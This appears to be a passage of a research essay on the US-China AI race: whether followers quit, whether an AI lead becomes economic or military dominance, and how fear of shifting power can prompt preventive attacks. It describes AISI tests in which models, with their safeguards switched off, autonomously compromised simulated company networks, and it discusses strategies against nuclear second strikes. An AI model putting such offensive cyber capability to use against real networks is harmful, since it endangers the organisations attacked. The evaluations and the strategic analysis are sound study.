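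Firms can also slow down without stopping for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can change its speed at any time, and the danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep to the pace of safety research, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, a leader would slow down at least briefly, even against a rival that always races. Between these limits, the firms may race or keep to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

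The follower never gives up in this model. When the firms are keeping pace with safety, a leader at the safe limit slows down and lets the follower race until it draws level. In one example, the leader is at 0.20 and the follower at 0.10. The leader slows to half speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, and both then advance at the safe pace. If the leader expected its rival to keep racing after catching up, slowing down would be worth 1.5 per cent less than racing, so the leader wouldn't slow down.

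In the model, the follower keeps going mainly because development costs nothing and a more capable follower always earns more. A real follower has to pay for chips, staff and electricity, so it might quit for the same reasons as a follower in a patent race.

### Why states may not quit

A company that leaves a patent race loses only its chance of the prize, but a state that gives up on AI still has to live with whatever its rival does. Vickers considers a race in which one player only wants to stop the other from winning. That player has an advantage because it can threaten to spend the full value of the prize on each move, while a player that wants the prize must keep enough money for the rest of the race. China could therefore keep up a strong effort to deny the United States a decisive lead even if it didn't plan to gain one itself.

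The follower may also have more at stake. If falling under a rival's control would hurt a state more than dominance would benefit the rival, the follower gains more than the leader from the next advance, as in the example with mild price competition. This gives the follower a reason to spend more.

A government can pay for research that a company would abandon, but this doesn't ensure that the follower catches up. Suppose a government pays for every sprint by a follower one step behind in the small race. The follower then always sprints, and the leader, knowing this, always sprints too and gets 80 instead of 22. Since both have the same top speed, the follower's chance of winning falls from 2 per cent to zero. The subsidy makes the race twice as fast as it would be if the follower had given up. To win, the follower needs a higher top speed, a better method or a leader that can't respond.

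The AI race may also have no finishing line. Second place is still worth something, because a country with the second-best AI can use it in factories, hospitals and weapons. A new method can also give a follower another chance later, as in the two-stage patent race. But the race would have a finishing line if the first side to reach some level of AI could prevent everyone else from reaching it. A private company a few months behind might then give up for lack of funding just when its government most wanted it to continue.

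### What spending shows so far

Chinese developers don't appear to have given up. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in working towards superintelligence. However, the announced budget may not all be spent, and it doesn't show that Alibaba would have spent less if it had been level with the leading American companies.

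The leading American companies spend far more on compute than their Chinese rivals, much as the leader in Vickers's tug of war works several times as hard as the follower. But a shortage of chips probably explains more of this gap than discouragement does. Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips, so they have turned to rented and smuggled ones, and discouraged companies would be unlikely to go to that trouble.

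Among American companies, which export controls don't hold back, falling behind has more often led to a bigger effort. Meta went on its hiring spree, and Google soon recovered. Both are very rich and were never far behind, so they are the followers that the models predict will try hardest. Both also survived, and a comparison of today's leading developers leaves out any company that fell behind and quit.

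The November 2026 limits on renting American chips will provide a better test, because they make it harder for Chinese developers to keep up but don't change how much they want to. If these companies and their government respond by spending much more on Chinese chips, they are trying harder. Huawei already expected fast growth in its chip revenue before the new limits, so only growth beyond that would count. The first clear sign of discouragement would be developers that can still get chips choosing to stop training large models and turn to cheaper products.

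## Whether an AI lead can become economic dominance before rivals catch up

A determined follower may catch up within months or years, so the leader has to use that time to gain an advantage that will outlast its lead. One possibility is economic size, which Tom Davidson examines in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though his conclusions are tentative. A country that outgrew everyone else could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson does not address whether other countries would use force to stop that country.

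### How a large economy could pull away

In recent history, countries' output has doubled roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, the larger one stays larger by the same factor.

Davidson argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include automating both mental and physical work, would change this. A country can already invest its output in machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI, it could spend output on chips and robots that do the work, and spend the extra output on still more chips and robots. The growth rate would therefore rise over time. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

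He illustrates the argument with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y is output, Y₀ is its starting level and k is a constant. This is the p = 2 case again, applied to a whole economy, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Suppose one economy is 50 per cent larger than another. If both grow at 3 per cent a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If the smaller one keeps following the same path 14 years behind, and growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, the gap becomes seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large and produces over 99 per cent of their combined output.

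The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output and China about 20 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the United States is seven and a half years ahead of China, and its economy would be almost 14 times as large as China's once output doubled every two years. In this form, the argument implies that the larger economy would extend its lead even if both countries got AGI on the same day.

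### Why a bloc needs more than half of world output

The first objection is that the trading bloc matters more than the country, because countries that trade with one another grow together. If the United States, with 25 per cent of world output, cut itself off, the countries that produce the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output.

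By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have about 50.5 per cent of world output. In his equation, such a narrow majority grows very slowly, reaching only 55 per cent by the time the outsiders' output has risen tenfold. If Australia alone changed sides, the bloc would have 49 per cent and start to fall behind. A bloc that began with 60 per cent would be much safer, since its share would reach 75 per cent by the time the outsiders' output had doubled.

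Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach a majority of world output alone. He bases this on Britain, whose share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent. The American share is 25 per cent and can't rise eightfold, so he applies the multiple to American output relative to everyone else's. That ratio goes from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States about 73 per cent of world output. The same calculation gives China two-thirds.

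The comparison with Britain shows that a technological leader can gain a much larger share of world output, but it is weak evidence of how fast this can happen. The 400 years begin more than two centuries before the industrial revolution, and Britain outgrew the rest of the world by only about half a percentage point a year over that period. Even at the end, other countries produced 92 per cent of world output, so Britain never had the problem of outgrowing most of its customers and suppliers. However, the United States wouldn't need to increase its share eightfold. If its output tripled while everyone else's stayed the same, it would produce half of world output.

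### What it costs to stop trading

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. Shares of world output would not change, so a leader with more than half would still have more than half afterwards.

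Recovering from such a cut would take 37 years at 3 per cent growth, 19 months if output doubled every year, and about seven weeks if it doubled every month. A leader might therefore accept a cut that no government would consider today. Davidson finds a gradual withdrawal especially plausible, because the leader's output would grow more slowly but never fall. The leader might also use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate a trade deal that still let it outgrow the others.

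This reply assumes that both sides lose about the same proportion. If a leader with 60 per cent of output fell to a third of its former level and the outsiders fell only to half of theirs, the two would be level. An AI leader could easily lose more than others, since it depends heavily on advanced chips. ASML also has a strong bargaining position if a second country is only six months behind, because it can wait and sell to that country instead.

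### Sales and foreign factories

Davidson is least sure about the spread of technology. Even if a leader stopped leaks and theft, it would still want to sell its AI abroad, and its customers would learn from what they bought.

AGI would make mental work abundant, but factories, raw materials and manual workers would remain scarce, and most of them are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to build robots with the machines in German factories, and those robots then build the next generation there. If several American companies compete to sell the AI, the German manufacturers may keep most of the profit. If only one company sold it, that company could charge far more, but Germany could still tax the factories.

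To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that make both the seller and the country richer, and Chinese AI companies might then win the customers. Davidson can imagine a small group trying it after seizing power and controlling the economy through obedient AI. He thinks an alliance led by the United States is more likely to try, by extending today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead.

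Kokotajlo points out that human spies don't speed up along with research. The same is true of engineers who reverse-engineer products, but those engineers could work much faster with AI nearly as good as the leader's. So whether the leader sells its best AI matters more than whether it sells the robots and other goods its AI designs.

### Whether the winners would stay together

Davidson's last objection is that a bloc would set a dangerous precedent by outgrowing the rest of the world. If 100 people had equal shares of world output, 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. After seven rounds, only two people would be left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

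Members of an alliance might take the risk anyway, use AI to make binding promises, or trust one another because they share an ideology such as democracy. Within a single country, the government could prevent a split. Davidson finds ideology and government power the most convincing answers. But government power helps only a country that has a majority by itself, and an alliance with 50.5 per cent would lose its majority if even a small member left.

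### From capability to output

Davidson's growth equation applies once AI and robots can do the work. Before that, companies have to reorganise, build factories and find electricity, and regulators have to approve new products. AI might design a drug in a day, for example, but trials on patients would still take years.

If leader and follower face the same delay, the leader keeps its head start. If the delays differ, the head start in output is

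lead in AI + follower's delay − leader's delay

If the leader is six months ahead in AI but needs 24 months to turn it into output, while the follower needs 18, both economies start to grow at the same time. A long delay also helps the follower when both face the same delay, because the follower has more time to copy the leader's AI before the leader's economy takes off.

Tasks that still need people also limit the gain. Suppose AI did half of all American work instantly and at no cost, and everyone it replaced moved to the other half. American output would double, raising the country's share of world output from 25 to 40 per cent if no other economy grew. For that share to reach half, AI would have to take over two-thirds of the work.

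Much of the remaining work would probably be physical. MERICS (2026), a German research institute that studies China, found that Chinese humanoid robots still lack precision and dexterity, and that companies mainly use them for narrow tasks and trials at particular sites. The robots' cost would have to fall by at least half before they made commercial sense.

### Adoption and productivity in the United States

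Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show that the share of American businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early autumn 2026. If it keeps rising at that pace, it will reach half in late 2029. The share is higher among large companies, with Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculating a recent average of 40.7 per cent for those with at least 250 employees.

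Surveys of executives give much higher figures. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), which covers nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 78 per cent of American companies used AI in some way. But much of this use is light. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census data, found that 57 per cent of businesses using AI did so in three or fewer functions.

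AI's effect on output has been small so far. In the four-country executive survey, 89 per cent of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and the average forecast across all respondents was a gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three. The survey ended in January 2026, before AI could do many of the long tasks it does now, so these forecasts may already be too low. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey from May and June in which 37 per cent of respondents credited AI with some increase in profit.

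National statistics don't separate AI from other causes, but they put an upper limit on its effect so far. American output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. At that rate it would take 33 years to double. In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, but in manufacturing the rate was only 0.3 per cent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). The manufacturing figure is more relevant because Davidson's feedback loop depends on factories that make more robots and chips.

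### Whether China is adopting AI faster

The surveys don't support the view of many American commentators that China is better at putting AI to use. The first three rows of the table come from *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and the last from China Innovation Watch.

| Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI, July 2024 | 83% | 65% |
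| Organisations using AI, March 2025 | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Working-age people using AI, November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| People using generative AI, late 2025 | 42.8% of the whole population | 54.6% of working-age adults |

The figures for China in the last two rows are about a month apart but differ almost threefold, so the definition of a user matters more than any difference between the countries. The United States is ahead per person in both rows. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), an interview from October, the economist Martin Chorzempa discussed why China may be less far ahead in adoption than many people assume.

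China's advantage in factories is much clearer. CSIS reports that China had 2,027,200 factory robots in 2024, against 393,700 in the United States. Even if the American stock doubled every year, it would take about 28 months to reach China's 2024 total. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The United States leads in cloud computing, which makes it easier for offices to adopt new software.

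AI companies in each country have followed these strengths. A RAND study of AI developers found more American firms in software, health care and scientific research, and more Chinese firms in robotics, manufacturing and energy (described in Zhou 2026, *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*). *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that AI in Chinese factories produces data that improves the AI, and that controls on chips may not stop this. If so, China could start behind in AI and still have the shorter delay in the industries that matter most to Davidson's argument.

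More factories help only if someone buys what they make. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices will keep China from leading. A Chinese manufacturer that can't sell everything it already makes has little reason to invest in making more.

### Ding's case for diffusion over invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a technological revolution favours the countries that spread a new technology through their whole economy, whether or not they invented it. As UBS summarises his history, Britain's early lead in steam power eventually gave way to American and German dominance. Ding expects AI to take decades to spread too, which he calls a "diffusion marathon" (*China vs. USA*, 2026). According to ChinaTalk, he also thinks China is much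 worse at spreading technology than people usually believe.

If Ding is right about the timescale, a lead of a few months in AI hardly matters. If AI takes 20 years to spread through one economy and 25 through the other, the five-year difference is ten times as long as a six-month lead. In Sytsma's model for RAND, a compounding gap also takes years to double.

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that people had to learn how to use steam engines and electric motors and redesign factories around them, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the redesign and train the staff. CSIS cites a Microsoft claim that AI is already spreading faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. Ding (2023) testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument concerns long-term economic growth and has less bearing on other ways that AI could affect national security.

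### How long a lead would have to last

Suppose the delays are equal, and the United States begins to double its output at regular intervals while the rest of the world's output stays the same. After a time equal to the American lead in AI, the rest of the world starts to grow at the same rate, and the shares stop changing. The table shows the final shares if the United States begins with 25 per cent of world output.

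| Time for output to double | Six-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| 12 months | 32% | 40% | 57% |
| 3 months | 57% | 84% | 99% |
| 1 month | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The United States gets a majority of world output only if its lead is longer than about 1.6 doubling times. Davidson estimates that physical capital, such as factories and robots, would double about once a year just after AGI. If output also doubled yearly, reaching a majority would take about 19 months. The best Chinese models in 2026 have been only five to eight months behind, and with a six-month lead, output would have to double at least once every 3.8 months. Anthropic expects strict controls to produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, so a yearly doubling would be enough only if the lead were in the upper half of that range.

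A leader would need less time if it already had many capable robots when AGI arrived, or if its AI improved greatly before the follower reached AGI. Allies also help, since a bloc that starts with 40 per cent needs a lead of only 0.6 doubling times. Withholding the best AI lengthens the lead itself. If American companies sold it abroad from the first day, the rest of the world would start growing almost immediately, and the shares in the table would not apply.

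A country might not keep even a large majority of world output. If technology eventually reached its limits, the followers would catch up and the leader's share would fall. Davidson argues that the leader could use its temporary advantage to claim resources in space, where almost all of the sun's energy goes. A country with 90 per cent of world output that took 90 per cent of those resources would keep its share after losing its technological lead. It is less clear that a country with 60 per cent of output could take more than 60 per cent of the resources, especially if other countries understood what was at stake.

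The same race is much harder for a single company. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion would need between eight and nine doublings to match it, which would take more than eight years at one doubling a year. To finish within nine months, it would have to double its factories and robots every month, and its government would have to allow it. Davidson considers this unlikely but possible. He later became somewhat less sceptical, because a company that had already gone through a software intelligence explosion would have much better AI to design the robots.

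## Whether an AI lead can become military dominance before rivals catch up

A country doesn't need most of the world's output to disarm a rival. Chan and colleagues think a modest lead in military research could be enough if AI progress becomes very fast. But armed forces take time to turn research into weapons, and the best Chinese models in 2026 have been only five to eight months behind the best American ones.

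### From a better model to a fielded weapon

Engineers have to design a new weapon, test it and manufacture it in quantity. Crews then have to learn to use it, and commanders have to agree on how to fight with it. Lockheed Martin won the main development contract for the F-35 fighter in October 2001. The first F-35 flew in December 2006, the first squadron was ready for combat in July 2015, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production only in March 2024. If AI had finished the original design in a day, the first squadron would still have taken about eight and a half years to be ready for combat.

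That comparison somewhat understates how much AI could speed up the work, because engineers spent much of the test period correcting faults and writing software, which AI could do faster. Governments also move faster when they are frightened. The Pentagon approved the Navy's Polaris missile in December 1956, and the first submarine went on patrol with it in November 1960. Even that took about four years, almost six times as long as an eight-month lead.

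| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Most calculations, drawings and software | Experiments on new materials |
| Testing | Some tests, by simulating them | Real flights and launches |
| Production | Planning, paperwork and quality checks | Building factories and getting materials |
| Training | Nearly all of it, if the weapon is autonomous | Practice by human crews |
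| Doctrine | War games and analysis | Persuading commanders to trust the result |

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, even without better robots. He bases this partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration, and 31 to 51 per cent on making and launching rockets.

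If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by only half to two-thirds. A tenfold saving would also require the cost of making and launching the rockets to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale thinks this is possible because the price of many parts mostly reflects engineering work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

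The follower's costs would fall too once it had similar AI. If the follower were six months behind and costs fell at a steady rate, they would have to halve every 1.8 months for the leader's costs to be a tenth of the follower's. A project that takes several years to build therefore needs very fast acceleration or a much longer lead than today's.

### Cyber operations as the fastest route

An AI system that breaks into computers needs no new factory, and its developer can test it on simulated networks and put it to use the same day. Progress has been very fast. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI estimated would take people about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

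AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs at a median cost of about $168, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 at $429. The models formed and tested their own ideas about the network's weaknesses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

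Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the conditions that limit these results:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automated defences but no security team to notice an intruder and respond, so the models didn't have to avoid detection.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no passwords. The result is therefore better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can break in from outside.
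- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search.

AISI still regards the results as a minimum, because success on one network doesn't show the most a model can do. The missing security team may also matter less than it seems. Testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA broke deep into the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations, and only one of them detected and contained the first intrusion (The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026)). Military networks probably have more watchful defenders, though.

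A lead of a few months can make a large difference on tasks like these. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. GPT-6 Astra followed about two months later. The security company Irregular tested both models on real systems, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The best Chinese and open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which is longer than the time between Sol and Astra.

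### Whether attack or defence gains more from a lead

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks AI helps attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Martin reports his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), but adds that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, while attacks had not risen to match. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

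In late November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September, but the attackers were using cheap open models and exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So a country doesn't need the best AI to damage badly maintained networks. A follower could hit the leader's hospitals and power companies even if the leader's AI were far better at attacking.

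A lead in finding new weaknesses helps most if the leader can repair its own systems quickly. Suppose the leader's AI finds a flaw in software that both countries use, and the follower's AI will find it six months later. If the leader publishes a repair, the follower can install it too. If the leader keeps the flaw secret and needs three months to repair its own systems, it can wait only three months before starting the repairs. With a lead of two months, it could never keep the flaw secret safely. Only the part of the lead that exceeds the repair time is useful, and some old industrial systems take years to repair.

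The compounding view is most convincing when applied to military dominance. If full automation made research ten times faster, as Chan and colleagues project, a six-month lead would equal about five years of progress at today's pace. The leader might be able to disable a rival's military communications and shut down the data centres it needs to catch up. But Chan and colleagues point out that cyber defences could also improve at the speed of AI, so attackers might not stay ahead for long. Weapons that need physical experiments and specialised materials would arrive much later.

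### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A nuclear-armed follower could answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. To dominate it, the leader would need to take away its second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to do this. A state could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation.

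Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, only low-frequency sound travels far, and the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, and satellites that detect their wakes on the surface.

Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites, along with others that search the water with pulses of light. The light could reach submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, because the satellites would see it only from time to time. The United States is already working on a constellation of radar satellites but won't launch the first until 2028.

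A country can protect its submarines much more cheaply than a rival can track them. It can jam the rival's sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its fleet close to home, where it can attack the rival's drones. Tom Stefanick expects submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least the next 20 years. But countries don't always respond in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter.

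Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles, are a more promising target for AI. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China parades its launchers through Beijing, and pictures of these parades can be used to train an AI system to recognise them.

Speed matters because the launchers move. If a truck can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, half an hour after the last sighting it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After ten minutes the area is only about 310 square kilometres, so an attacker that analyses its images instantly and fires from a nearby submarine would need far fewer warheads. The defender can undo much of this advantage without advanced technology, since a truck that drives twice as fast makes the area four times as large. The defender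 can also cover roads with netting and build decoys.

### Command systems and missile defence

Cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to break a rival's nuclear command system, but the American system has more than 150 separate parts, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. An intruder would have to stay inside these networks undetected for a long time, and couldn't rehearse the attack on the real target because the rehearsal might look like the start of a nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that fast autonomous weapons could attack command centres directly.

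Even a completely successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead, and the Modern War Institute at West Point says Russia reportedly still has it. A cyberattack would probably be more useful for delaying a response while other weapons carried out the destruction.

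Missile defence has failed mainly because attacking is cheaper. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, but AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, while he forecasts a tenfold reduction for military hardware. A tenfold reduction would only make the two costs equal, and an attacker could still add cheap decoys. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a planned American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

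### How certain an attacker would have to be

Suppose a rival has ten nuclear submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 90 per cent, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one. Establishing that reliability with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 successful trials in a row, and no country can hold even one realistic trial against a rival's whole fleet.

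Not everyone thinks that an attacker needs this much certainty. If a first strike destroyed 90 per cent of a rival's 300 warheads and missile defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest, three would get through. Most academic specialists think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would be enough to deter an attack, but American governments have long planned on the basis that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. An AI lead that limited the damage this much might make American threats more believable without making an attack safe. Even with better AI, how much damage a leader would accept is a political question.

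Pimpale thinks AI could also weaken the moral barrier to a first strike. More accurate missiles can destroy their targets with much smaller warheads, and he estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. The attacker would still be exposed to retaliation from any weapons it missed.

The speed of the follower's response matters as much as the technology. Satellites and interceptors are easy to see, so a rival has time to build more launchers or hide them better. Software that finds launchers in existing satellite images could improve greatly without anyone outside noticing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a very fast takeoff could therefore make a rival's weapons temporarily vulnerable, although the leader would also need time to test the software and change its own plans.

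*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is less optimistic. It argues that nuclear weapons only delay the leader's dominance, because a country without comparable AI would eventually be unable to protect its arsenal, however large. This is plausible if the gap keeps growing for years. But the delay may last long enough for a follower that is six months behind and catching up.

### The American nuclear monopoly

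The closest precedent is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It tested its first in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The American monopoly lasted 49 months, at least six times as long as the recent lag between American and Chinese AI models.

For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. Declassified government figures give 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In the early years, teams needed about two days to assemble each bomb by hand, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. The United States added more than two-thirds of the 1949 stockpile in the last year or so of its monopoly. It had a large usable force only towards the end of the four years in which it alone had the technology.

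The American monopoly on nuclear weapons gave the United States much less influence than one might expect. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union began a blockade of West Berlin that lasted almost eleven months. The United States supplied the city by air instead of threatening to bomb Moscow. It had only a few dozen bombs, which might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. American leaders also doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they didn't want to start another war.

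AI differs from the bomb in several ways, which don't all favour the same side. An AI lead might be more useful than the bomb was, because AI could also help design other weapons and find a rival's laboratories. If leads compound, the leader might also get further ahead during its monopoly, whereas America's bombs didn't help it build better ones.

On the other hand, China and Russia now have nuclear weapons, unlike the Soviet Union in 1945. The bomb was also a finished weapon whose effects everyone could see at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas a better AI model affects most kinds of warfare only after the slower steps of design, production and training.

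It may also be harder to tell when an AI monopoly begins or ends than it was with nuclear weapons. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the Soviet nuclear test, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the evidence at first. The Modern War Institute points out that no filter will detect the first superintelligent AI. A leader might not know that it had a decisive advantage until the follower had caught up.

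### When a large lead remains unusable

Mateusz argues that even a very large advantage might not allow a country to impose its will. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and have violently repelled every attempt to contact them. India could easily defeat them, but not in a morally acceptable way. Similarly, the United States might become strong enough to win a war against China and its partners, but only with losses it would not accept. Or it might get better terms in negotiations without being able to dictate them.

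North Korea is a better comparison than North Sentinel, an island that nobody has much to gain from controlling. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but have had little success forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes. Winter-Levy explains that between nuclear powers, the side that cares more and will accept more risk can often prevail over the stronger side. A state that believes its survival is at stake will usually care more than a leading state that wants to extend its influence.

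But a leader might not need to govern its rival. The American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq came from trying to decide who would rule those countries, which is much harder than destroying equipment. Even without a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, a leader could protect its position for years by disabling the rival's largest data centres. If the rival regarded those data centres as essential to its survival, it might threaten nuclear retaliation for an attack on them too.

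## How fear of a tipping balance changes what rivals do

A follower that expects to lose the ability to defend itself has a reason to act before that happens, even if the leader has no plan to attack. The leader can promise restraint, but once it is far ahead nobody can hold it to the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon described it in 1995 as one way two rational states can end up in a war both would rather avoid. Robert Powell developed the idea in 2006 and stressed the danger of large, rapid shifts in power.

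### A war that both sides would pay to avoid

Suppose two states divide something worth 100 this year and 100 next year. If they go to war, the winner takes everything for both years, and each side loses 20 by fighting. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 20 per cent next year.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most 100 this year. Next year a war would be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to the declining state, so the rising state would not need to give it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the declining state, so it attacks.

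The war wastes 40, and both states would be better off if the rising state instead gave up all of this year's 100 and 40 of next year's. The declining state would get 140 instead of 120, and the rising state would get 60 instead of 40. But next year the rising state would do better to keep the 40, and the declining state knows this.

A smaller shift in power would not cause a war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, a war next year would still be worth 30 to it, and the rising state would have to offer that much to avoid one. In this example, the declining state attacks only if it expects its chance to fall below 40 per cent. A slow shift is also safer, because the rising state can compensate the declining state for each small loss of power as it happens.

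### Which side expects to decline

If s is positive in the equation dD/dt = sD, the follower expects to fall further behind. If s is negative, the follower gains by waiting and the leader's advantage shrinks, so the leader might be tempted to disable its rival's data centres while it still can. The compounding view can therefore give the follower a reason to attack early, while the imitation view can give the leader one.

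The follower probably has the stronger reason to act, since it fears for its survival. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. A government that tells its voters an AI lead will be decisive may add to this danger, because its rival hears the claim too.

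Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power so far. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he compares a nuclear crisis to an auction that the weaker side can win by accepting more risk. If better missile defences threatened its deterrent, a nuclear-armed follower could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the leader's territory. Its position would then not collapse as the declining state's does in the example.

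But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. Suppose the declining state thinks its chance of winning will either fall from 70 to 20 per cent or stay at 70. It still attacks if it is more than 60 per cent confident of the fall. Sarah Kreps therefore thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because each side has to guess what the other has, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because speed makes developers cut corners on safety and security.

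### Threatening to sabotage the leader

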